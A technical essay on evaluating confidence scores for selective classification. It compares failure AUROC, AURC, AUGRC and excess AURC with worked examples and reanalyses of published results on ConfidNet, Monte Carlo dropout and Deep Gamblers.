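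These measures can't evaluate a distance. They also can't evaluate ConfidNet's output, which is a single number, because the formulas require a probability for each class. Platt scaling can get around this by fitting an S-shaped curve that converts a score into a probability of being right. Jaeger and colleagues used it to compute calibration errors for scores outside the range 0 to 1, and found that some alternatives to softmax were competitively calibrated. Such a test evaluates the score and the fitted curve together.

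### When a cut on the ranking is enough

Jaeger and colleagues claim that ranking is enough when a use only separates high scores from low ones and does not interpret their values. This applies to both the banker with limited time and the laboratory with an error limit, because each can set a threshold on validation data without knowing what a score of 0.8 means.

In Jaeger and colleagues' test, a threshold chosen to keep the error rate within 15% did so on ordinary images but not on corrupted ones. This result is not a reason to prefer calibration, because *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* notes that distribution shifts usually damage calibration as well as ranking.

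Ranking predictions by confidence is not enough when the cost of an error differs from case to case. Suppose a manual review costs a bank €50, a wrong decision on a small loan costs €200, and one on a large loan costs €10,000. If a prediction is right with probability p, accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of an error. For a small loan with p = 0.80, that is €40, so the bank should accept the prediction. For a large loan with p = 0.99, it is €100, so the bank should review the prediction. No single threshold on the ranking can produce both decisions, because the bank reviews the prediction that is more likely to be right. Halved scores would be useless here because none would exceed 0.5, so the bank would review every application.

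If loans come in only two sizes, the bank can set a separate threshold for each, and ranking within each size is enough. If every loan has a different value, the bank needs to know for each possible value which score corresponds to an error probability of €50 divided by the cost of an error. Finding all those scores amounts to working out the error probability for each score, which is calibration. The claim therefore holds for uses with one or a few thresholds. When every loan has a different value, the raw score still need not be calibrated, but it has to be converted to a probability before the bank can decide.

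Overall calibration may still not be enough for this bank. Suppose a tenth of the predictions with a score of 0.9 concern loans where an error costs €400, and only 72% of those predictions are right. The rest concern loans where an error costs less, and 92% of them are right. Overall, 90% are right, which matches the score, so the ECE doesn't reveal the problem. The bank would accept the predictions in the €400 group expecting errors to cost an average of €40 per prediction, when the actual average is €112.

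### What calibration methods did to failure detection

In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tested the common, long-standing assumption that better-calibrated confidence also makes errors easier to filter out. They used four network designs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and one on ImageNet, to compare ordinary training with five methods known to improve calibration. Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies with confidence. Label smoothing replaces the target probability of 1 with a slightly lower one. The remaining two methods also discourage extreme outputs.

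The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for the combinations of network and method whose calibration errors they report. ECE and failure AUROC are percentages, and AURC is multiplied by 1,000.

| Network | Training | ECE | Failure AUROC | AURC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet110 | Ordinary | 4.14 | 90.76 | 9.94 |
| ResNet110 | Mixup | 2.97 | 86.93 | 15.05 |
| ResNet110 | Focal loss | 1.60 | 90.70 | 10.70 |
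| DenseNet | Ordinary | 2.96 | 92.87 | 6.20 |
| DenseNet | Mixup | 1.39 | 91.17 | 8.57 |
| DenseNet | Focal loss | 1.36 | 92.31 | 7.17 |

Calibration improved in every case, but ranking did not improve in any of them. Label smoothing harmed ranking the most, lowering the failure AUROC of ResNet110 to 81.89%. Focal loss made little difference on ResNet110, where the changes were within the variation between training runs. Results on ImageNet were similar. There were exceptions on CIFAR-100, where mixup lowered the AURC on three of the four networks. On at least two of those three, the failure AUROC still fell slightly, and the AURC improved because the classifier was more accurate.

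Zhu and colleagues attribute the damage to how these methods reduce overconfidence. The methods lower confidence on correct predictions as well as wrong ones, which erases some of the difference in confidence between easy and hard images. The overall ECE improves because the average confidence moves closer to the accuracy, but the scores of right and wrong predictions overlap more. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) found that many out-of-distribution detection methods also hinder failure detection.

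Training can improve both ranking and calibration. Zhu and colleagues also tried training methods designed to find flat minima, which are settings of the network's weights where small changes barely affect the loss. Combining two such methods raised the failure AUROC of ResNet110 on CIFAR-10 to 93.76% and cut its ECE to 0.50%. Ranking can also improve while calibration worsens. On CIFAR-100, one of the two methods, which averages the weights from different stages of training, raised the failure AUROC of a wide network from 87.75% to 89.23%, but its ECE worsened from 7.19% to 7.61%.

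### Recalibrating a trained classifier

Methods that adjust the scores after training do not change the classifier, so their effect on ranking is easier to work out. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* shows that an adjustment that preserves the order of the scores accepts the same cases at every coverage. This holds only if different scores stay different. Histogram binning replaces all scores in an interval with one value, which creates ties and makes the choice among the tied cases random.

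Temperature scaling, the most widely used adjustment, divides the network's raw outputs by a constant T before the softmax. It can change how images rank by confidence, because each confidence score depends on the outputs for all the classes. Suppose one image has probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 for two classes and almost zero for the other eight, while a second has 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the other nine. With T = 2, the highest probabilities become 0.75 and 0.51, so the first image now ranks above the second.

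Such changes seem to matter little in practice. Zhu and colleagues found that temperature scaling improved failure detection negligibly even when they chose T on the test set, and slightly worsened it when they chose T on validation data. Galil and colleagues had reported in 2023 that temperature scaling can improve selective prediction. Both findings are compatible with a small reordering that sometimes helps. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* reports that temperature scaling improved the ECE on CIFAR-100 but hardly affected selective accuracy. Averaging five separately trained networks, which can reorder predictions much more, brought the largest gains.

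### Calibration that improves ranking

Calibration constrains ranking when it has to hold within many groups of inputs, a requirement called multicalibration. Suppose a hospital has two scanners with equal numbers of images, and its classifier is right on 99% of images from one and 81% from the other. A constant score of 0.9 is calibrated overall but wrong for both scanners. Correcting it for each scanner gives scores of 0.99 and 0.81, which raises the failure AUROC from 0.5 to 0.75. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* draws on a 2025 result that strong multicalibration is equivalent to accurately predicting the model's own loss. This suggests training a second model to predict the classifier's errors as a practical check. If the second model predicts them better than the existing confidence score does, the ranking can still be improved.

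Zhou and colleagues approach the connection from the other side, by turning the AURC into a training loss intended to improve calibration. They start from a formula that writes the AURC as a weighted average:

AURC = E[−ln(1 − G(s)) · loss]

Here G(s) is the share of cases with a score no higher than s. A case at the median has a weight of 0.69 and one at the 99th percentile has 4.6, so the loss on confident predictions counts most. Zhou and colleagues consider the order among very confident predictions mostly unimportant, and propose a version in which the weight stops rising above a chosen score.

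The theoretical argument is weaker than the results. It assumes a score that perfectly separates right from wrong predictions, which no real score does, and shows that such a score would make it possible to correct the model's outputs without increasing its calibration error. The AURC used in evaluation also can't reward calibration, because it counts each error as 1 and doesn't change when every score is halved. The training version replaces these error counts with cross-entropy, the negative log-likelihood of each case, which does reward accurate probabilities. The ranking only determines how much each case counts.

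The version with capped weights had a lower ECE than ordinary cross-entropy in all ten combinations of network and data set, and the plain AURC loss did in eight. On CIFAR-10, however, the capped version also lowered accuracy on all four networks. For ResNet50, the ECE fell from 3.00% to 1.69%, but accuracy fell from 94.51% to 92.52%, which means 36% more errors. Zhou and colleagues' main results include no measure of ranking, so they don't show whether the new loss would help catch errors. In the same experiments, a variant of focal loss worsened calibration on every CIFAR-10 network, whereas Zhu and colleagues measured large improvements. Even a method known for improving calibration therefore needs to be tested on the classifier in question.

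### Which uses need which property

| Use | Ranking | Calibration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Withholding predictions below one threshold | Yes | No |
| Sending a fixed number of cases to a reviewer | Yes | No |
| Keeping the error rate under a limit | Yes | No |
| Rejecting unfamiliar inputs | Yes, by the outlier label | No |
| Estimating how many predictions in a batch are wrong | No | Yes, on average |
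| Showing a user how likely an answer is to be right | Yes | Yes |
| Deciding when the cost of an error varies by case | Yes | Yes, at each cost level |

Calibration alone is rarely enough. A hospital planning staff time may only need to know that about 100 of the next 1,000 readings will be wrong, and a score of 0.9 on every reading is sufficient for that. But a patient needs a probability specific to her own diagnosis, which a constant score can't provide.

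For uses that need both good ranking and accurate probabilities, the right-or-wrong version of the Brier score can be interpreted as an average loss over thresholds, using a formula for proper scoring rules in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*. At threshold t, accepting a wrong prediction incurs a loss of t, and withholding a right one incurs a loss of 1 − t. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so it suits a confidence score whose users will differ widely in how they weigh these two errors and will take the stated probability at face value. An evaluator should still report the failure AUROC and the ECE beside it, because a poor Brier score doesn't show whether the scores need rescaling, which is easy, or a better ranking, which is usually hard to achieve.

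## Comparing scores that change the classifier

Many methods that improve a confidence ranking also change the classifier. In Monte Carlo dropout, the class with the highest average probability over many runs can differ from the class that a single run would predict, and SelectiveNet trains the classifier along with the selection rule. Because these methods make different errors, their failure labels also differ, and a higher failure AUROC may only mean that a method's errors were easier to detect.

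### A better ranking and a worse system

Suppose classifier A makes 50 errors on 1,000 cases, and its confidence score doesn't separate them from correct predictions, so its failure AUROC is 0.50. Classifier B makes the same 50 errors, and its score also doesn't separate them from correct predictions. But B misclassifies another 50 cases that A gets right, and it gives these its lowest scores.

B has 900 correct predictions and 100 wrong ones, which makes 90,000 pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction. The 50 easy errors account for 45,000 pairs, all in the right order. The other 50 account for the remaining 45,000, and on average half of those are in the right order. B's failure AUROC is therefore 67,500/90,000, or 0.75. The table shows how many silent failures to expect from each system.

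| Cases accepted | Silent failures with A | Silent failures with B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 50 | 100 |
| 950 | 47.5 | 50 |
| 900 | 45 | 47.4 |
| 500 | 25 | 26.3 |

B is worse than A at every coverage. When both systems withhold 100 cases, B catches about 53 errors and A only 5, yet B lets more errors through. Nearly all the errors B catches are ones A never made. A correctly ranks ahead on AURC, the average selective risk (0.050 against 0.054, where lower is better).

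The area under the precision-recall curve is even more misleading here. It is about 0.05 for A and 0.60 for B when errors are the class to detect. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) warns that this measure can rise because a model detects its errors better or because it makes more of them. Jaeger and colleagues add that the measure typically peaks at the beginning of training, when the classifier is at its worst.

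### Ashukha and colleagues' warning

In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) pointed out that detecting a model's errors is itself a classification problem, with "correct" and "wrong" as the two classes. Each model creates a different version of that problem, so they concluded that failure AUROCs "cannot be directly compared between different models".

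Their objection doesn't apply to most outlier AUROCs, because the images and their outlier labels are the same for every model. Adversarial attacks are an exception, since an attack usually produces different images for different models.

Ashukha and colleagues point to an alternative, which is to plot accuracy against the share of cases rejected. Comparing models' accuracy on cases that score above a fixed threshold, such as 0.9, would not work, because one model might accept 95% of cases at that threshold and another only 60%.

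Failure AUROCs from different classifiers can still be compared to a limited extent. Each one describes how well a system ranks its own errors, and a large gap between two systems deserves an explanation. But the A and B example shows that a higher AUROC does not establish that a system is safer, or even that its score is better at detecting the errors both systems make.

### ConfidNet and Monte Carlo dropout

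A few months before that warning, Corbière and colleagues had made such a comparison, reporting that ConfidNet, their learned confidence score, outperformed Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. ConfidNet's failure AUROC was 92.12% against 92.08% for dropout on CIFAR-10, and 86.28% against 86.09% on CIFAR-100. The gaps were wider on the precision-recall measure they emphasised, at 49.94% against 46.40% on CIFAR-10 and 73.68% against 72.59% on CIFAR-100.

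According to the paper, all the methods used the same classification network. Even if they also shared its weights, the averaged predictions of Monte Carlo dropout can differ from the predictions that ConfidNet scores.

Jaeger and colleagues trained both methods again, with a slightly smaller network and additional data augmentation. They used the highest averaged probability as the score for Monte Carlo dropout. The table gives accuracy and failure AUROC in percent and AURC multiplied by 1,000. The corrupted images include blurred and noisy versions of the originals, and their results are averaged over five levels of severity.

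| Test images | Method | Accuracy | Failure AUROC | AURC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | ConfidNet | 94.3 | 94.2 | 5.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | Monte Carlo dropout | 94.5 | 94.1 | 5.23 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | ConfidNet | 72.8 | 87.8 | 88.8 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | Monte Carlo dropout | 75.0 | 86.6 | 81.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | ConfidNet | 73.3 | 88.9 | 72.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Monte Carlo dropout | 75.5 | 87.5 | 67.0 |
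| CIFAR-100, corrupted | ConfidNet | 44.9 | 84.6 | 290 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | Monte Carlo dropout | 48.8 | 82.1 | 269 |

ConfidNet has the higher failure AUROC in all four tests, which confirms the original finding. But Monte Carlo dropout makes fewer classification errors, and its AURC is better in all four. Among the 12 scores that Jaeger and colleagues tested with this kind of network, ConfidNet ranked first on CIFAR-100 by failure AUROC and sixth by AURC.

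Jaeger and colleagues conclude that Monte Carlo dropout is superior on the ordinary test images of both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The evidence for CIFAR-10 is very weak. The AURCs differ by 0.00009, so the average error rate among accepted predictions differs by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. The results on CIFAR-100 and on corrupted images are much stronger evidence.

The reversal also depends on how the evaluator turns the averaged outputs into a score. Corbière and colleagues used entropy, which measures how evenly the averaged probability is spread over the classes. When Jaeger and colleagues tested Monte Carlo dropout with entropy, its AURC was 5.43 on CIFAR-10, slightly worse than ConfidNet's, and 72.4 on CIFAR-100, almost the same as ConfidNet's. ConfidNet and this original baseline are therefore nearly tied under joint scoring on ordinary images, although ConfidNet's failure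 AUROC on CIFAR-100 is 3.3 points higher. On corrupted images, Monte Carlo dropout has the better AURC with either score.

*Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2020), an extended version of the first ConfidNet paper, had already reported a similar result. It added the AURC to the comparison, again with entropy as the baseline's score. On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet had the higher failure AUROC (87.17% against 86.71%) but the worse AURC (108.46 against 101.41). On CIFAR-10 it was better on both measures, with an AURC of 11.78 against 13.31. The abstract nevertheless claims an advantage over strong baselines on every benchmark.

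Joint scoring can favour the less accurate classifier. On ordinary test images from CAMELYON, a tissue dataset, ConfidNet had an accuracy of 94.0% and Monte Carlo dropout had 95.2%. But ConfidNet's failure AUROC was five points higher, at 95.6%, which outweighed its additional errors. Its AURC was 5.04, compared with 6.93 for Monte Carlo dropout, where lower is better.

### When only the score varies

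Failure AUROC compares ranking quality fairly when every score applies to the same predictions. The errors are then identical, so a higher AUROC can only come from a better ranking. Distances to the training images and temperature scaling both meet this condition because neither changes the predicted class.

ConfidNet is designed to leave the classifier's predictions unchanged. Corbière and colleagues freeze the classifier before they train the confidence network on the classifier's internal features. They later adjust the layers that extract those features, but only in a separate copy.

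Jaeger and colleagues compare ConfidNet with the softmax baseline at equal classifier accuracy. On CIFAR-100, where accuracy was 73.3% and the networks were apparently the same, ConfidNet had a failure AUROC of 88.9% and an AURC of 72.7, compared with 87.3% and 77.4 for the baseline. On CIFAR-10, ConfidNet reduced the AURC from 5.62 to 5.32. Corbière and colleagues were therefore right that their score ranks these predictions better than softmax does.

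But a better classifier was available than the one behind the CIFAR-100 result. Jaeger and colleagues used validation data to decide, separately for each score, whether to train the classifier with dropout. On CIFAR-100, they used dropout for ConfidNet but not for the main softmax baseline, whose classifier reached 75.1% accuracy. That baseline had an AURC of 70.2, better than ConfidNet's 72.7. Its failure AUROC was almost the same as that of the softmax baseline on the weaker classifier. A developer who compared scores only on the weaker classifier would have chosen ConfidNet over this better system.

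Freezing the weights does not make a comparison of confidence scores fair if one method also changes the predictions. To compare Monte Carlo dropout with ConfidNet purely as scores, an evaluator could keep the classes predicted by a single run and use the repeated runs only to compute confidence. This would test the scores fairly, but few people would deploy such a system, because a user who has already done 50 runs has little reason to discard the more accurate averaged predictions.

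### Can failure AUROC correct for accuracy?

*Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022) defends using AUROC to compare network designs with different accuracies, arguing that it effectively "normalizes" the accuracy differences that make other metrics less useful. This is partly right. If a classifier made twice as many errors of exactly the same kinds, its failure AUROC would stay the same, while its AURC would get worse. Someone comparing how well designs rank their own predictions therefore has a reason to prefer a measure that doesn't simply reward accuracy.

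The correction works only for the number of errors, but better classifiers usually also make different kinds of errors. Suppose a developer improves classifier B's training until it no longer makes the 50 easy errors, which turns it into classifier A. The failure AUROC falls from 0.75 to 0.50, although the remaining 50 errors are scored exactly as before.

Jaeger and colleagues mention this possibility when they compare convolutional networks, the older standard design for images, with vision transformers. The transformers were more accurate on most data sets but ranked their predictions about equally well. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that ranking may have been harder for the transformers because they made fewer detectable errors.

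A partial check is to compare the rankings only on cases where both classifiers are right or both are wrong. In the A and B example, this leaves 900 correct predictions and 50 errors, and both failure AUROCs are 0.50. B's whole advantage therefore comes from errors that only B makes. Because the check ignores cases where only one classifier is right, it can help explain a gap but can't determine which system to deploy.

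### Choosing a system or a score

A hospital choosing between complete systems doesn't need to know whether a reduction in silent failures comes from the classifier or from the score. Traub and colleagues describe preventing errors and detecting the remaining ones as two routes to the same goal. The hospital's situation determines the test cases and their correct labels, the coverage or error limit, and the time available per case, so these should be the same for every system. Everything else can vary, including the network and its training. If 50 runs per image exceed the time limit, Monte Carlo dropout is not an option, and the hospital has to compare ConfidNet with other systems that need only one or two runs.

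When the hospital can't change its classifier, for example because a regulator has approved it, the predictions must stay fixed too. Failure AUROC is then a fair general measure of how well a score ranks predictions, though two scores with equal AUROCs can still perform differently at the threshold the hospital needs.

Scoring methods that require retraining are harder to compare, because the predictions can't be held fixed. Jaeger and colleagues fix the network design and training procedure, except where a method requires a change, and count any remaining change in accuracy as an effect of the method. They recommend the AURC as the main result, since reporting accuracy and failure AUROC separately leaves open how to weigh them. Researchers should still report both alongside it, because a method can win on AURC by making the classifier more accurate without improving the confidence score.

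Swapping the scores can show whether a system's advantage comes from its classifier or its score. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) evaluates each trained system with both its own selection score and the softmax baseline. It reports, as earlier work did, that SelectiveNet does better with the softmax baseline. If so, any advantage of SelectiveNet over an ordinary classifier must come from how it trains the classifier, since its own score is weaker than the baseline.

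Jaeger and colleagues found a similar pattern with Deep Gamblers, a method that trains a classifier together with a score for abstaining. On CIFAR-100, that score had an AURC of 89.8. The softmax score from a network also trained with Deep Gamblers had an AURC of 66.3, the best of any convolutional system on that dataset. This comparison does not isolate the effect of changing the score, because the softmax version also used Monte Carlo dropout and a different training setting.

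The training procedure needs to be the same because it alone can have a large effect. When Jaeger and colleagues trained Deep Gamblers on CIFAR-10 with their own procedure, its error rate at full coverage was 4.94%, compared with 6.12% in the original paper. At 95% coverage, the error rates were 2.69% and 3.49%. A researcher who trained a new method with the better procedure but copied the older figures for Deep Gamblers would mistake the effect of the training procedure for an advantage of the new score.

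## Averaging performance over all thresholds

Several of those comparisons were decided on AURC, sometimes by tiny margins, but the AURC depends heavily on a few predictions at the top of the ranking. In 2024, the research group that had recommended the AURC proposed replacing it with the AUGRC.

### From the curve to the AURC

In the ten-prediction example, with errors at ranks 3, 8 and 10, the AURC is the average of the ten selective risks: (0 + 0 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … + 3/10) / 10 = 0.187. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets this figure as the expected selective risk at a coverage chosen uniformly at random.

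The AURC can also be split into one contribution per error. An error at rank j counts whenever the system accepts k predictions and k is at least j, and it then adds 1/k to the selective risk. Averaged over all n coverages, it contributes

w_j = (1/n) · (1/j + 1/(j+1) + … + 1/n)

In the example, the errors at ranks 3, 8 and 10 contribute 0.143, 0.034 and 0.010 to the AURC. The error at rank 3 accounts for 77% of the total.

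With 1,000 predictions, an error at rank 1 contributes 0.00749 and an error at rank 500 contributes 0.00069, so the top-ranked error counts about 11 times as much. In a large test, the most confident tenth of the predictions carries 33% of the total weight and the least confident half carries 15%.

This happens because the selective risk at low coverage is an error rate over very few cases. With one accepted prediction, it can only be 0 or 1. It is undefined at zero coverage, and *Conservative Decisions with Risk Scores* (2025) warns of convergence problems as coverage approaches zero.

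### Generalized risk and the AUGRC

Traub and colleagues divide the number of silent failures by the number of all cases instead of the number of accepted ones. They call the result the generalized risk, which equals coverage times selective risk. In the example, it is 0 for the first two coverages, 0.1 for the next five, then 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. It can't fall as the system accepts more cases, and it is 0 at zero coverage.

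The AUGRC is the area under this curve. Joining the points with straight lines, starting from 0 at zero coverage, gives 0.105. A plain average of the ten values gives 0.12. The two versions differ by the error rate divided by 2n, which is negligible in a test with thousands of cases.

An error at rank j is a silent failure at n − j + 1 of the n coverages. It adds 1/n at each of them, so it contributes (n − j + 1)/n² to the plain average. (The appendix by Traub and colleagues has −1 in place of +1, which would give the last-ranked error a negative weight.) With 1,000 predictions, an error at rank 1 now weighs only about twice as much as one at rank 500.

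The AUGRC depends only on the accuracy, acc, and the failure AUROC. This follows from comparing two cases drawn at random. Using the second case's score as the threshold is equivalent to picking a coverage uniformly at random, so the AUGRC is the probability that the first case is wrong and scores at least as high as the second.

If the second case is right, the first must be wrong and outrank it. The probability of all this is acc · (1 − acc) · (1 − AUROC). If both cases are wrong, which has probability (1 − acc)², the first outranks the second half the time. Adding the two gives

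AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · acc · (1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)²

In the example, the first term is 6/21 · 0.7 · 0.3 = 0.06 and the second is 0.045, so the sum is again 0.105. Traub and colleagues describe the AUGRC as the probability that, of two random cases, both are wrong or a wrong one outranks a right one. But that probability is twice the AUGRC, because it doesn't matter which case is drawn first.

The formula shows that the AUGRC falls, and so improves, whenever accuracy or failure AUROC rises and the other stays fixed. Its derivative is −acc · (1 − acc) with respect to AUROC and −[acc · (1 − AUROC) + AUROC · (1 − acc)] with respect to accuracy. Both derivatives are negative for any accuracy between 0 and 1.

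The formula also shows how much the AUGRC falls with each improvement. A system with 95% accuracy and a failure AUROC of 0.94 has an AUGRC of 0.0041. Raising the AUROC to 0.97 lowers the AUGRC to 0.0027, while halving the error rate and keeping the AUROC at 0.94 lowers it to 0.0018.

When two scores apply to the same predictions, accuracy is fixed and the AUGRC is a linear function of the failure AUROC. The two measures then always rank the scores in the same order, so the AUGRC adds information only when the classifiers differ too. In the previous section's example, the AUGRC is 0.025 for classifier A and 0.0275 for classifier B, so it correctly ranks A as better despite A's lower AUROC.

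### Subtracting the perfect ranking

In 2018, Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv introduced the excess AURC, which is the AURC minus the AURC that a perfect ranking of the same predictions would achieve. They intended it to measure ranking without the effect of accuracy.

A perfect score puts all right predictions first, so the selective risk stays at 0 until coverage c reaches acc. Beyond that point, a share acc of all cases is accepted and right, and a share c − acc is accepted and wrong. The selective risk is therefore 1 − acc/c, and the area under it from acc to 1 is

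AURC of a perfect ranking = (1 − acc) + acc · ln(acc)

This is 0.050 at 70% accuracy and 0.005 at 90%.

A random score leaves the expected error rate unchanged at every coverage, so its expected AURC is 1 − acc. Subtracting the perfect AURC leaves an excess of −acc · ln(acc), which is 0.250 at 70% accuracy and 0.049 at 95%. A random score therefore looks about five times better on the more accurate classifier, even though it can't separate correct predictions from errors on either one.

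An informative score can even have a higher, and therefore worse, excess AURC than a random score on a more accurate classifier. In the ten-prediction example, a perfect ranking would have an AURC of 0.065, so the score's excess is 0.122. A random score on a classifier that made only one error in ten predictions would have an expected excess of 0.09.

A normalised version divides the excess by −acc · ln(acc), so a perfect score gets 0 and a random one gets 1 at any accuracy. It still gives confident errors the extra weight they have in the AURC. Subtracting the perfect AUGRC leaves (1 − AUROC) · acc · (1 − acc), which still depends on accuracy. Dividing that by acc · (1 − acc) gives 1 − AUROC, so the failure AUROC can be reported when only ranking matters.

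When the predictions are fixed, the excess AURC subtracts the same number from every score, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them. *Better than Average* (2026) uses it this way to compare methods of summarising uncertainty in image segmentation, separately for each underlying model. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, use it across different classifiers, but say it still depends on the error rate and also report a measure of classification performance.

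The perfect ranking also shows when no confidence score can help. At coverage c, accuracy among the accepted predictions can't exceed acc/c. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested eight small language models on diagnosing ultra-rare diseases, and the best model ranked the correct disease first in 4.6% of cases. Even a perfect confidence score could not raise accuracy above 46% for the most confident tenth of that model's answers, yet the score's excess AURC would be 0, the best possible value.

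### The case for replacing the AURC

Traub and colleagues set five requirements for a metric that averages over thresholds. It should respond to both accuracy and ranking, improve when either improves and the other stays fixed, and judge a ranking by how many swaps would make it perfect, as AUROC does. It should also accept any kind of confidence score and allow error measures other than right or wrong. They find that only the AUGRC meets all five, and that the AURC fails the second and third.

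Three rankings of the ten predictions illustrate the failure. The rival ranking, from the first section, has errors at ranks 6, 7 and 8.

| Score | Ranks of the errors | Failure AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 3, 8, 10 | 0.71 | 0.187 | 0.105 |
| Rival | 6, 7, 8 | 0.71 | 0.146 | 0.105 |
| Third score | 5, 7, 8 | 0.67 | 0.166 | 0.115 |

The third score has a lower AUROC than the original but a better AURC.

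This is a fault only if AUROC is the right measure of ranking quality, which is the point in dispute. The AURC does improve with the ranking in a simpler sense, because it always falls when an error moves below a correct prediction, or when a wrong prediction becomes right and the scores stay the same. The AURC and AUGRC can disagree when some errors move down and others move up. Moving an error from rank j to rank j + 1, past a correct prediction, lowers the AURC by 1/(jn), but lowers the AUGRC by 1/n² at any rank. The requirement about swaps therefore comes close to assuming that the AUGRC is right.

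Their experiments show that the choice of metric matters in practice. They ranked the 13 confidence scores in the benchmark of Jaeger and colleagues by each metric, and the top three changed on five of the six data sets.

They also report that the rankings are stable, based on statistical tests across 500 random resamples of each test set. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a score that wins on only 60% of 500 resamples would easily pass such a test, and with more resamples, smaller differences would pass too. The tests don't establish that the same score would win on a new set of images.

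The most persuasive evidence comes from a comparison on CIFAR-10 between the abstention score of Deep Gamblers and Monte Carlo dropout scored by entropy. Deep Gamblers had higher accuracy and a higher failure AUROC, but Monte Carlo dropout had the better AURC. Among the 13 scores, Deep Gamblers ranked eighth by AURC and third by AUGRC, while Monte Carlo dropout with entropy ranked fifth by AURC and seventh by AUGRC.

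Deep Gamblers made 446 errors, but only four were among its most confident 27% of predictions. These four caused the first four peaks in its selective-risk curve and substantially worsened its AURC. Traub and colleagues found that the most confident errors of both methods were on images that were ambiguous or mislabelled, so the AURC had penalised Deep Gamblers largely for predictions that differed from doubtful labels.

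In a test of 10,000 images, one mislabelled image counted as an error at rank 1 adds 0.98 to an AURC multiplied by 1,000. On CIFAR-10, the AURCs of ConfidNet and Monte Carlo dropout with entropy differed by only 0.11 on that scale. The same error adds 0.10 to the AUGRC, but the two methods' AUGRCs differ by only 0.03. The AUGRC therefore reduces the influence of a mislabelled image, but such small differences are still not trustworthy. An evaluator using either metric should look at the most confident errors, which takes minutes when there are only a few.

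Three of the four people who recommended the AURC in 2023, including Jaeger, also co-wrote the 2024 paper. In 2023, they wrote that the AURC could be read as directly assessing the rate of silent failures. That description fits the AUGRC better, because the AURC divides by a different number of cases at each threshold. Some of their earlier conclusions still hold under the AUGRC. No score consistently beats the softmax baseline, and Monte Carlo dropout with the highest averaged probability as its confidence score still beats ConfidNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

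### Estimating the average from a sample

A few confident errors also make the AURC hard to estimate. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, studied how the AURC of a test set relates to its population value. The population weight of an error at percentile G of the ranking is −ln(1 − G), as in the calibration loss described earlier, and it grows without limit towards the top. In a sample of n cases, the weight is n · w_j, the sum of reciprocals derived above, which can't exceed about 7.5 with 1,000 cases or 9.8 with 10,000.

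The sample can't show exactly where its most confident cases would rank in the population. The top case among 1,000 might be in the top thousandth of all cases or the top ten-thousandth, and the population weights for those two positions are 6.9 and 9.2. According to their formula, the estimated weight is typically off by 0.03 for a case at the median, 0.3 at the 99th percentile and 1.3 for the top-ranked case.

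They prove that the AURC of a sample still converges to the population value, with an error that shrinks in proportion to √(ln(n)/n). This is slightly slower than the 1/√n of an ordinary average. (The abstract puts n outside the root, which would mean much faster convergence, but the proof supports only the slower rate.)

They divided test sets of images and product reviews into batches of 8 to 1,024 cases and compared each batch's AURC with that of the full set. The standard estimate got closer to the full-set value as the batches grew. A simpler approximation, SELE, stayed well below that value, and twice SELE was usually too high. Because they treated the full test set as the population, the experiments don't show how far a full test set's AURC may be from the true value.

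Researchers also calculate the area in different ways. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins the points with straight lines and averages from the first accepted case onwards, which would give 0.191 for the ten predictions instead of 0.187. The paper also warns that pooling the predictions of separately trained models can give an AURC quite different from the average of their AURCs, because the models' scores are not on the same scale. *ShiftGuard* (2026) averages over all possible orders of tied cases, since the AURC could otherwise depend on the order of cases in a file. These choices rarely matter when one program evaluates every method, but they do when a researcher copies a competitor's AURC from another paper.

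### Should confident errors weigh more?

At any single coverage, selective risk and generalized risk rank systems the same way, because both are proportional to the number of accepted errors. Their averages, the AURC and the AUGRC, differ only in how much weight they give to each coverage. The AURC gives more weight to low coverage because it divides the number of accepted errors by the number of accepted cases, while the AUGRC always divides by all n cases.

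Herzog and colleagues considered the AUGRC but kept the excess AURC as their main measure because the AUGRC gives less weight to confident errors. They tested detectors of malicious Android apps over 30 months, during which both malware and legitimate apps kept changing. A confident error is especially worrying in this setting because the detector never refers the app to an analyst, even if the threshold becomes stricter.

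About 8% of all predictions on their data were wrong, and for most of the scoring functions, between 3.4% and 7.0% of the most confident tenth were wrong as well. With so many confident errors, no single image or app can decide the result, unlike in the CIFAR-10 case, where four doubtful images did. Some of these errors may still be labelling mistakes, since the labels depend on how many antivirus programs flagged an app and can change over time.

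However, the way the detectors would operate gives little reason to give high-confidence errors extra weight. In the simulated deployment, the threshold was meant to refer 400 apps a month, on average about 12% of those arriving, so the system would accept about 88%. At that coverage, an accepted error counts once whether its confidence was very high or only moderate. Herzog and colleagues also test the quota directly with two other measures, which are closer to what an analyst would experience. Choosing between the excess AURC and the AUGRC made little difference overall, since they ranked the scoring functions similarly (rank correlation 0.91).

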